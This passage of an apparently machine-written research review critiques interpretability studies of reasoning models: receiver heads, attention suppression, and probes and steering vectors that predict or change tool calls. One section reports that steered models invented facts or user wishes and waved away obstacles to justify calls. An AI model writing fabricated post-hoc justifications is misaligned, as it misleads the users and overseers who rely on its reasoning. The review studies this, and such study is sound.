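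Noise in the resampling measure probably lowers this correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. A sentence's position could also raise or lower the correlation. Sentences late in a trace share attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues left out the nearest four sentences but didn't otherwise correct for position. They report that exploratory checks gave no sign that it invalidates their findings.

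### Removing receiver heads

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, removing them should do more damage than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer, choosing them at random where possible.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
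|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512 produced a significant gap of almost ten points (p = 0.02), but that was more than a quarter of the model's heads, so the result doesn't show that the top 16 do anything special. The experiment also measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model became worse at backtracking or catching errors.

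A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, removed receiver heads and measured the importance of sentences again. The importance of plans doubled, while that of computation fell. If these heads carry the influence of plans, removing them should have made plans less important. The experiment used one problem and 12 continuations, so the result could easily be noise, and the same intervention had no significant effect in Qwen3-14B.

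Bogdan and colleagues also ran the same traces through the base version of the Qwen model. The sentences that stood out most received up to 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the distilled model as in the base model. The distilled Llama model showed no such difference from its base version, which weakens the case that training on reasoning traces taught the Qwen model to concentrate its attention.

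### Pivotal sentences or stock openings

Plans and doubts tend to open with stock phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me", so receiver heads might respond to the phrase rather than the sentence's role. In the base-16 trace, Bogdan and colleagues give six examples of sentences that receive high attention. Three of them begin with "Wait" or "But wait", compared with nine of the first 74 sentences in the trace. Six chosen examples can't settle the question, but they are what we would expect if the heads detect "Wait".

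The averaging could make this worse. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.12 on the word "Wait" and nothing on the rest of the sentence. The sentence's average is 0.02 if it has six tokens, but 0.005 if it has 24. A short stock sentence can therefore score four times as high as a long one with the same opening.

A sentence's resampling importance is harder to explain by its wording. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of its suggestion to convert the number to decimal. All five begin with "Let me", but only two led to the right answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes two steps in a geometry solution where the model suspects an error, both beginning "Alternatively, maybe". One had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, but the other, in which the model found a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

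Attention could correlate with a sentence's importance even if it only detects certain phrases, because the phrases themselves carry some information. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which annotates how the steps of a trace relate to one another, found that steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model commented on them positively and 45.6% of the time when it commented negatively. However, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing words like "wait" does little harm to RL-trained models, so these models may often not need them.

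A lexical control would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could add "Wait" to ordinary sentences, remove it from pivotal ones and recalculate the receiver-head scores, much as Ma and colleagues did with sparse features. They could also check whether receiver heads favour the second "Alternatively, maybe" step over the first. Neither *Thought Anchors* nor the follow-ups described here report such a test.

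### Other models and other tasks

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, applied the methods to invented criminal cases. It also found high-kurtosis receiver heads in the distilled Llama model, mostly in layers 19 to 31. Bogdan and colleagues did not see this concentration in later layers when the same model did mathematics, so which heads qualify as receiver heads may depend on the text.

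Average attention to a sentence was again only weakly correlated with its resampling importance (a correlation of 0.23), and most of the important sentences received less attention than average. However, this test did not restrict the average to receiver heads, and the resampling for the small Qwen model covered only five cases with ten continuations each. The important sentences were mostly recalled facts, not plans or doubts, which makes sense for a task that consists of weighing evidence. Planning and backtracking therefore aren't always the pivotal parts of a trace.

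*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on grade-school arithmetic. The receiver heads were in later layers in Qwen and mainly in early layers in Gemma. The study defines receiver heads as the top 1% of heads in each model, so it can't show that reasoning models have more of them. It also didn't match trace lengths, and longer traces allow higher kurtosis.

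Another way to choose heads is to use labels. *ATTNPO* (2026) had three language models mark steps as essential or redundant, kept the steps on which all three agreed, and looked for heads that attend more to the essential ones while the model writes its final answer. This targets usefulness more directly than kurtosis does. But the labels come from reading the text, so a head could score well by responding to the same cues in the text as the labellers.

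These questions matter in practice because researchers have begun to use attention in training. *ATTNPO* uses it to supervise the steps of a trace, and *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* uses it to decide which parts of a trace get more credit in reinforcement learning. If the chosen heads respond partly to stock phrases, such training could reward a model for writing more of those phrases.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

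Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression to test links between sentences. They blocked all attention to one sentence, ran the model over the same trace and measured how much the token probabilities changed in each later sentence. Their measure was the log KL divergence at each token, averaged over the sentence.

In the base-16 trace, this linked the sentence that completes the decimal value, 419,430, to a much later one where the model has repeated the calculation and says "That seems correct". The two sentences share no words. We would expect this link if the model compares the new result with the old one, so it is one of the more promising signs of real verification in a trace. A less convincing link connects a doubt about whether a leading zero affects the count to the later explanation that leading zeros don't count, since the model may partly be repeating the phrase.

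JeaniceK and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them. One of their long-range links joined two sentences that both contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". They suspect that some such links come from induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence of words that appeared earlier.

Across the 20 traces, the effects of suppression and resampling had a correlation of only 0.20. The two methods measure somewhat different things, since suppression keeps the later text fixed while resampling lets it change. Suppression also gives the model a trace with a gap in it, unlike anything it normally processes.

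*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that suppression measures changes in the probabilities of all the words the model might have written, not in the probability of the sentence it wrote. Suppose the model wrote "Wait" next, and suppression leaves the probability of that word at 0.5. If the probabilities of "So" and "Now" change from 0.25 each to 0.45 and 0.05, the KL divergence is still about 0.26.

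*ReasoningFlow* tested suppression scores on traces from QwQ-32B, an RL-trained model, by using them to predict annotated links between each step and the earlier steps it builds on. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than always choosing the nearest steps. The annotations come from reading the text, so the model may depend on steps that a reader wouldn't connect. Still, suppression scores should predict the links better than distance does before anyone uses them to describe how the reasoning is structured. Macar and colleagues say in their slides that methods based on text and on model internals "converge on same sentences", but correlations of about 0.2 are too weak to support that claim.

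### What attention adds to probes

A probe can indicate that a sentence is a check, but not what the model is checking. Attention can point to the earlier result that the check draws on, and blocking attention to that result can test whether the check depends on it. Jeong and colleagues similarly used masking to show that a probe's signal depends on the preceding tokens.

Attention is less useful than a probe for prediction because a sentence has no receiver-head score until the model has written at least five more sentences. A probe can work as soon as the sentence ends. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, probes identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy in five models, outperforming classifiers that used only the text. Without the earlier context, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

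However, those labels came from the models' own gradients, so they may favour a probe on hidden states over a text classifier. The gradients were also only modestly informative. Removing steps in a gradient-based order left a smaller set of steps than removing them in random order in nine of ten comparisons, but the difference was at most four percentage points of the trace. The researchers also discarded everything after the point where the model could already answer, and most verification comes after that point.

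A clear attention link doesn't show what the model does with the information. In the trace for x + 5 = 17, when the check attends to the 17 in the problem, the model could be comparing its result with that number or just copying it. Researchers could extend the test with the planted error x = 13 by taking cases where the model flags the mismatch and blocking attention from the check to the original equation. If the model then misses the error, but still flags it when they block attention to the same number of other tokens, the check depends on the equation.

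## Predicting a tool call before it is written

Tool calls are easier to label than backtracking, because people and language models often disagree about where a trace backtracks. To use a tool such as a search engine or a calculator, a model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the surrounding software reads this text and runs the tool. The software logs each call, so nobody has to interpret the trace to know whether the model made one. The call also comes after the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens later, so a signal at the start of the trace is unlikely to reflect only that the model is about to write the call.

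The main confound is now the user's request. If someone asks about the weather and the model has a weather tool, almost anyone could predict the call from the request. A probe might predict it by detecting what the user wants, without detecting any decision by the model.

### A readout before the first word of reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models can choose an action before they begin to reason in text. They studied two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and also ran their probes on GPT-OSS-20B.

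The experiments used two benchmarks. Each When2Call example has a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of the examples. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The other benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with tools that suit the request and one with tools that don't.

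For each example, the researchers recorded whether the model called a tool. They trained linear probes to predict this from the hidden state at nine positions, from the token just before the reasoning to the first token after it. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

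Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that comes with thinking, but it may instead come from a difference in the tokens being read. Just before the reasoning, every example has the same token from the prompt template, while 5% of the way through, the token differs from trace to trace. The hidden state there must also help predict the next word, which could make the information about tools harder to read. Later tokens can still get that information from the earlier position through attention, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less certain.

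The probe's predictions before the reasoning matched its predictions at the end more than 80% of the time. The late predictions are almost always right, so this agreement rate is close to the accuracy of the early predictions and adds little to the AUROC. The early predictions could still be wrong in up to a fifth of cases.

### Pushing the model toward a call

To test whether the signal affects behavior, the researchers took hidden states from just before the reasoning and subtracted the mean for examples without a tool call from the mean for examples with one. They added the resulting vector to encourage calls and subtracted it to suppress them, testing each direction on 100 new examples. The table shows how often the action changed at the strongest setting.

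| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

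The interventions were very strong, however. Adding the vector once would move the average state without a tool call to the average state with a tool call, but the researchers added 4 to 12 times the vector, and 10 to 30 times for GLM on BFCL. They also kept steering while the model wrote its trace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the state before reasoning.

Steering Qwen3-4B also worked less well without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest setting induced a call in 29% of cases, compared with 62% with reasoning. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, removing it shouldn't weaken steering so much. In thinking mode, the steering vector can distort a long reasoning trace, and the model then conditions its action on that trace.

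In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the examples that steering changed also had longer unsteered traces, on average, than those it didn't. On When2Call, Qwen's unsteered traces averaged 420 tokens where steering induced a call and 158 where it didn't. Steering may have worked mainly on requests where the model's decision was already less certain.

### "Play baby Shark"

In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark", and the only tool is a function that sets the volume. Before the model starts reasoning, the probe puts the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model replies that the function can't play music.

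The steered model starts with the same observation. It then writes "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", decides to set the volume to 100, and does so. A keyword list would count the "Wait" as backtracking, and the model does abandon a correct conclusion, but the trace doesn't show that an added vector caused this.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered response with the unsteered one and chose one of six descriptions of the change. They agreed on the description for 161 of the calls that steering induced. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, input values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak excuse.

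Suppressing a call had a different effect, with invented support in only four of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed. More often, the output showed lengthy hesitation (29) or a visible change of direction (32). One steered model had a request for a salon in Pleasanton and a tool that could search by city. Its output expressed worry about whether the state was also needed, followed by a request to the user for more details.

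These results show that a model can write a plausible justification for an action whose cause is outside the trace, but not how often this happens without steering. A model that calls an unsuitable tool can also hardly avoid inventing details, because it has to fill in the tool's inputs. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction.

### Does the probe detect a decision or the request?

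In the "Baby Shark" example, a person who saw only the request and the volume function would also predict that the model won't call it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, either for the request alone or for the request with the list of tools. An AUROC above 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret, because a classifier given only the text might score just as high.

A text classifier could probably do well on both benchmarks. In When2Call, an empty list of tools makes the outcome obvious. In the BFCL test, the examples that call for a tool come from a different part of the benchmark than those that don't, so a probe might partly be detecting the source. Sahoo and colleagues' probes for types of reasoning had the same problem.

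Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did run a request-only baseline in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, though their question was which tool a model should call. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over a few example requests to get a "tool vector". They then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar vector.

On BFCL, a small sentence encoder that saw only the request, without even the list of tools, identified the right tool 81% of the time. The hidden states mostly did worse:

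| Model | Right tool written by the model | Right tool read from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |

The base Gemma model almost never named the right tool, even when the researchers started the answer for it, but a readout of its hidden states usually identified that tool. The readout therefore wasn't detecting a choice that the model went on to make. In the instruction-tuned models, the readout was much less accurate than the model's own tool call.

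The hidden states reflect more than the request. Wu and colleagues kept the request fixed and deleted the needed tool from the list in the prompt. In 35 cases across three models, the model named another tool from the list instead. The final-layer hidden state predicted the replacement in 22 of these cases after the deletion, compared with 7 before it. But a text classifier that saw both the request and the list might do well too.

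### Steering from one tool to another

Wu and colleagues also steered models by adding 0.7 times the difference between two tool vectors, only once, at the last token of the prompt. This is far gentler than the steering by Esakkiraja and colleagues. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of 210 tool pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs.

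Steering could work just by making the first token of the tool's name more likely. To test this, the researchers compared the steering direction with an "output direction" built from the weights that score the names' first tokens. They also removed the part of the steering direction that lies along the output direction. The table gives the number of successful switches out of 210, for tools renamed so that no two names began with the same token.

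| Model | Layer | Steering direction | With output part removed | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 |

At the last layer, steering works only by promoting the word. In the middle layers, most of the effect remains after removing the part of the steering vector that promotes the word directly. This removal test is a stronger version of the logit-lens test that Ward and colleagues applied to backtracking, because it measures what the model does once that part is gone.

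However, the result concerns only the moment when the model writes the tool's name, because the prompts already contained the opening of the call. The model wrote no reasoning trace before the name, so the experiment can't show that a model has chosen a tool before it reasons.

### Deciding whether to speak

*Why2Speak* comes closer to the right comparison. In its task, Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Like the decision to call a tool, this is a recorded choice between acting and not acting.

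Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier based on the words of the conversation. This difference is small given the standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.053. The probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the trace, but reached 0.976 at the end.

For a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, a probe at the same point in the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the words. This shows that the method can find an early decision when there is one, so the low score for the reasoning model is unlikely to mean that the probe was too weak.

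The late score of 0.976 is less informative because the model may have already written what it will do by the end of the trace. The word-based classifier used only the conversation, and a classifier that used the trace might do as well as the probe.

The early result also depends on the input. These figures come from 196 three-line contexts. On full conversations, the probe did do modestly better than the words at predicting the decision before the reasoning, but the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

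The results may differ from those of the tool-calling probes because the tasks differ. When a request and a list of tools make the right action obvious, the model could settle on it immediately, or the probe could just be recognizing the situation. In these conversations, the outcome is hard to predict from the text, so the probe has less to recognize and the model may have more to work out.

### Calls in longer tasks

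Agents usually choose tools repeatedly, with access to the results of earlier steps. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on multi-step tasks from an Nvidia function-calling dataset. The probes used hidden states from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the 32 tokens before each step, to predict whether the step required a tool.

Probes on SAE features were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw hidden states did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because people can inspect them. But the top features for GPT-OSS include ones for numbers, mathematical expressions and legal language, which seem to reflect the subject of a request more than a decision to act. Tatsat and Shater report no text-only baseline.

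The probe's labels come from the correct next action in the dataset, not from what the model did, so the probe learns whether the task needs a tool. When GPT-OSS ran the tasks itself, it skipped the call on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions. The probe also flagged 74% of all the steps that required a tool, so it responded about equally often whether or not the model went on to make the call. The probe therefore seems to follow the task rather than the model's choice, and its flags may not show that the model "knew" it should call a tool. They could still be useful in a monitor for missed calls.

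On a new benchmark, multi-turn BFCL tasks, the sparse-feature probes agreed with the correct action 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The error rates that Tatsat and Shater report imply that about 88% of these steps required a tool, so always predicting "tool" would have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe.

Wu and colleagues tested probes on multi-turn airline customer-service tasks, using the models' own calls as labels. Just before the model wrote a tool's name, the probes identified it with 61–89% accuracy among five to nine tools. Always guessing the most common tool would have scored at most 57%. Accuracy held up when they replaced the names with arbitrary tags and tested each probe on a different set of tags, so the probes didn't depend on particular names.

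The controls for these probes were shuffled labels and random noise, which don't test how well the preceding dialogue predicts the next call. For example, an agent that has just looked up a booking may be likely to change or cancel it. Using a similar readout, the tool vectors, to override the model's own choice didn't reliably help. Success on 20 airline tasks changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

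### Probes for wrong calls

For monitoring, predicting whether a tool call will be wrong may matter more than predicting whether one is coming. Wu and colleagues found that models made more errors when a request was about equally close to two tool vectors. The difference in closeness, measured before the model wrote the tool's name, distinguished wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. The model's probabilities for the tools' full names did about as well but took longer to compute. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are rough.

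In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 750 BFCL examples each and left the least accurate models out of the main probe analysis. Their probes read the last token of the finished call, so they can't predict a call before the model writes it, but the software could use them to stop a bad call before running it.

Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those for 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those for models with about 8 billion. False alarms are a practical problem. To catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes for the largest models had to flag about 34% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, these probes would catch 90 errors and raise about 306 false alarms. The probes for the smaller models flagged 50–60% of correct calls.

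Many of the probes also detected kinds of error they weren't trained on. They were trained on wrong values, missing inputs and broken syntax, but had an AUROC above 0.75 for unnecessary calls, invented names and inputs of the wrong type. Yeats and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

Programming language offers a simpler explanation for part of this. Qwen3-8B was about 96% accurate on the Python examples but only 60% on Java and 62% on JavaScript. Java and JavaScript make up a fifth of the examples but account for 59 of the model's 84 errors. A rule that flags every Java or JavaScript call and no others would have an AUROC of 0.78. It would score 0.77 for Llama-3.3-70B, so programming language can't explain why probes do better on larger models. A fair test would still compare right and wrong calls within each language, much as Bulut compared attempts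 at the same problem.

### What an early readout shows about the reasoning

Before a model writes its first token, its hidden state depends only on the prompt, so a probe at that point gives every run on the same prompt the same score. As with forecasts of backtracking, even a perfectly accurate probability doesn't identify which runs will include a call.

Even when a tool call can be predicted reliably, the model may still need to reason before making it. Anyone can predict that a competent student will solve 12 + 5 correctly, but the student still has to do the sum. The base model in *Why2Speak* depended on its reasoning. Without a reasoning trace, it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first.

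Some of that difference comes from having a trace, regardless of its content. The researchers therefore compared keeping the first half of the real trace with replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Keeping the real half moved decisions back toward those the model made with its full reasoning. The effect was modest but statistically reliable, so the content of the trace had some influence on the action.

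Cases where a model does the wrong thing can help separate its decision from the request. Han and colleagues used such cases for multiple-choice questions, and their reader usually gave the model's wrong answer rather than the correct one. For tool calls, the equivalent would be requests where the model calls a tool it shouldn't, or fails to call one it should. If a probe applied before the reasoning predicts these mistakes better than a text classifier trained on the same model's actions, it is probably detecting something about the model's choice. If it predicts the correct action instead, it is probably detecting features of the request.

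## Needing a tool and deciding to call one

Before a model calls a calculator or a search engine, a probe on its hidden states might detect that the model cannot answer reliably by itself, or that it is about to make the call. A probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning begins could be picking up either one. One can occur without the other, because a model may answer without a tool when it needs one, or use a calculator for a sum it always gets right.

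### Need measured by ten attempts

Researchers usually let people or a strong language model decide which questions need a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define need separately for each model. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of words. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it gave at least one wrong answer.

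They used 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the models called it. The first five columns of figures are percentages of the arithmetic problems, and the last is the total mismatch on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch | TruthfulQA mismatch |
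|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen3-8B made 1,526 needless calculator calls and missed 140 necessary ones, so 1,666 of its 4,000 decisions (41.7%) didn't match its need. It called the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed one, but also on 45% of those it could reliably solve without it. If it had never called the calculator, the mismatch rate would have been only 14.5%. Llama-3.2-3B did worse, calling the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it didn't.

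The main error varied by task. Qwen3-8B called a tool too often on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it missed necessary calls (17.9% of questions) more often than it made needless ones (13.2%).

The definition of need is strict. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten attempts. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five attempts to 34.7% with fifteen. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from borderline problems where either choice is defensible.

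A model may also need help that the tool can't provide. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' scores without a tool with their scores when they had to use one. GPT-OSS-120B needed help describing 350 of 500 entities, but a web search improved only 44% of those answers and made 32% of the other 150 worse. A missed call is therefore not always a mistake. The paper's small networks, trained on hidden states, predicted need better than the models' own statements did, but they didn't reliably predict whether the tool would help.

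### From recognition to action

Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one, using hidden states from the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In most models, the need probe reached 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but in a much smaller region on TruthfulQA. The call probe reached 0.4 nearly everywhere on both datasets.

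They then compared the two probes' directions. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions were fairly similar on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds, they were nearly perpendicular. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B, where the cosine similarity at the last layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

To locate the errors, the researchers compared whether the model needed a tool on each question, whether the need probe predicted that it did, and whether the model called one. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the probe's prediction was right, often with high confidence. They call this a knowing-doing gap and conclude that most errors occur when models recognize whether a tool is needed but don't act accordingly.

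They also used the need probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one otherwise. The table compares the resulting mismatch with that of the model's own choices on held-out questions. The figures for never calling come from the full datasets.

| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Never call | Follow the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
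| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The probe beats both alternatives in every row, so it could be useful in practice. But these numbers show why the error tracing is weak evidence about what the model recognizes. The last column is the probe's error rate, because the action always followed the probe. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the model chose wrongly on 41.6% of problems and the probe on 9.4%. Even if all the probe's errors fell on problems where the model chose wrongly, the probe would still be right on more than three-quarters of those problems.

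Any accurate predictor of whether a tool is needed would produce this result, even one with no access to the model. Suppose a short program predicts need with 90% accuracy by counting digits and operators. Using its predictions to trace the model's errors would also place most of them between "recognition" and action, even though all the recognition would be in the program, not the model.

The models' own statements don't reliably show whether a tool is needed either. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues asked models whether a tool was necessary, the yes-or-no answers had an MCC of only 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every TruthfulQA question. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, asking also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, so the question is not a neutral measurement.

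### Guiding the decision with one sentence

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) makes a similar claim but focuses more on using the signal. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments that test calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step execution at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, the six models tested solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. When tools were available, the models called them too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

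Telling the models to use tools sparingly also suppressed necessary calls. Asking them to reason about the decision first helped in some cases, but the Llama models then described calls that they never made. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

The researchers labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it in one attempt without tools. A linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden states, using all layers together, predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Their method, Probe&Prefill, compares the probe's output with a threshold and then writes the first sentence of the model's response, which says either that the model will answer directly or that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest of the response and can still call a tool after the first sentence, or answer without one, whichever that sentence said.

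At a threshold of 0.5, Probe&Prefill cut tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Among prompts with a comparable loss of accuracy, the best cut calls by only 4.2%. Probe&Prefill's effect on accuracy differed widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining 5.2.

A more informative experiment kept the inserted sentences and changed the signal used to choose between them. With about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B was 90.4% accurate when the probe's output was the signal. It was 87.1% accurate when the signal was its own answer to whether it could do the task without tools, and 85.6% when the signal was the probability that it would start with a call. The hidden states therefore held more useful information about whether a tool was needed than either the model's answer or its probability of starting with a call.

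The test on agentic search is less convincing. Sun and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B on six question-answering datasets from Search-o1, a framework in which a model searches while it reasons. The largest reduction was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches nearly as much, to 312, with an accuracy of 36.0%. On HotpotQA, the same prompt led to fewer searches than the probe (367 against 404), though the probe's accuracy was 2.8 points higher, a difference of seven questions out of 250.

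Most of the reduction in searches on these two datasets was therefore possible without a probe. The paper's summary does not show this because it compares the probe with the most accurate prompt for each dataset, not the one that led to the fewest searches. It also uses the best threshold for each dataset, which favours the probe. On another dataset, Natural Questions, the probe saved only 6% of searches and reduced accuracy by 2.8 points.

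### Why some needs are easier to read

The two studies' results on factual questions seem to conflict, since the need for a tool was easy to detect in When2Tool and harder in TruthfulQA. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The easy factual tasks in When2Tool ask for things like the capital of France, while the hard ones ask about things that don't exist, such as the "coolant class" of "Taskforce Nimbus-73". No model can know the answer, and the strange name makes that clear.

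TruthfulQA has no such divide. Most of its questions look ordinary, and many invite a popular misconception. A model that has learned the misconception may have no internal sign that anything is missing. Cheng, Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that the need for a tool is easier to detect when a question's wording reflects its difficulty, as in a long sum.

The results also look further apart than they are because they are reported in different measures. If a probe's scores are bell-shaped in two classes of equal size and spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.76, and an AUROC of 0.80 to only about 0.45. On the real questions in the Search-o1 datasets, probes trained on each dataset had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. That would be an MCC of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, close to what Cheng, Fan and colleagues found on TruthfulQA.

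A model's need for factual help can still be partly read from its hidden states. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model began to write, whether its answer would be correct. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets and did better than the models' stated confidence. They were much weaker on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7, according to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026). So the need for help with arithmetic isn't always easier to read than the need for help with facts. Cheng, Fan and colleagues used bare sums, whose difficulty is visible in the problem itself.

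### Difficulty and topic words

So the need probes may mainly detect questions that look hard. Cheng, Fan and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems from 13 templates, which range from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers. A text classifier could recognize most of these templates from the operators and the length. They report no text-classifier baseline, and Sun and colleagues report none for need.

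Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish easy from hard tasks, ignoring whether the model had solved them. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy and the difficulty probe 82.2%. The need probe also had more training examples, including medium tasks, so labelling by need may account for only part of this small gap. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the need probe may depend on surface cues to difficulty.

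Lugoloobi and colleagues compared probes with word-based classifiers on competition mathematics. Both predicted from the question alone how hard students find a problem and how often the model solves it. The figures are rank correlations with the true values.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Model's success, probe | Model's success, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
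| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

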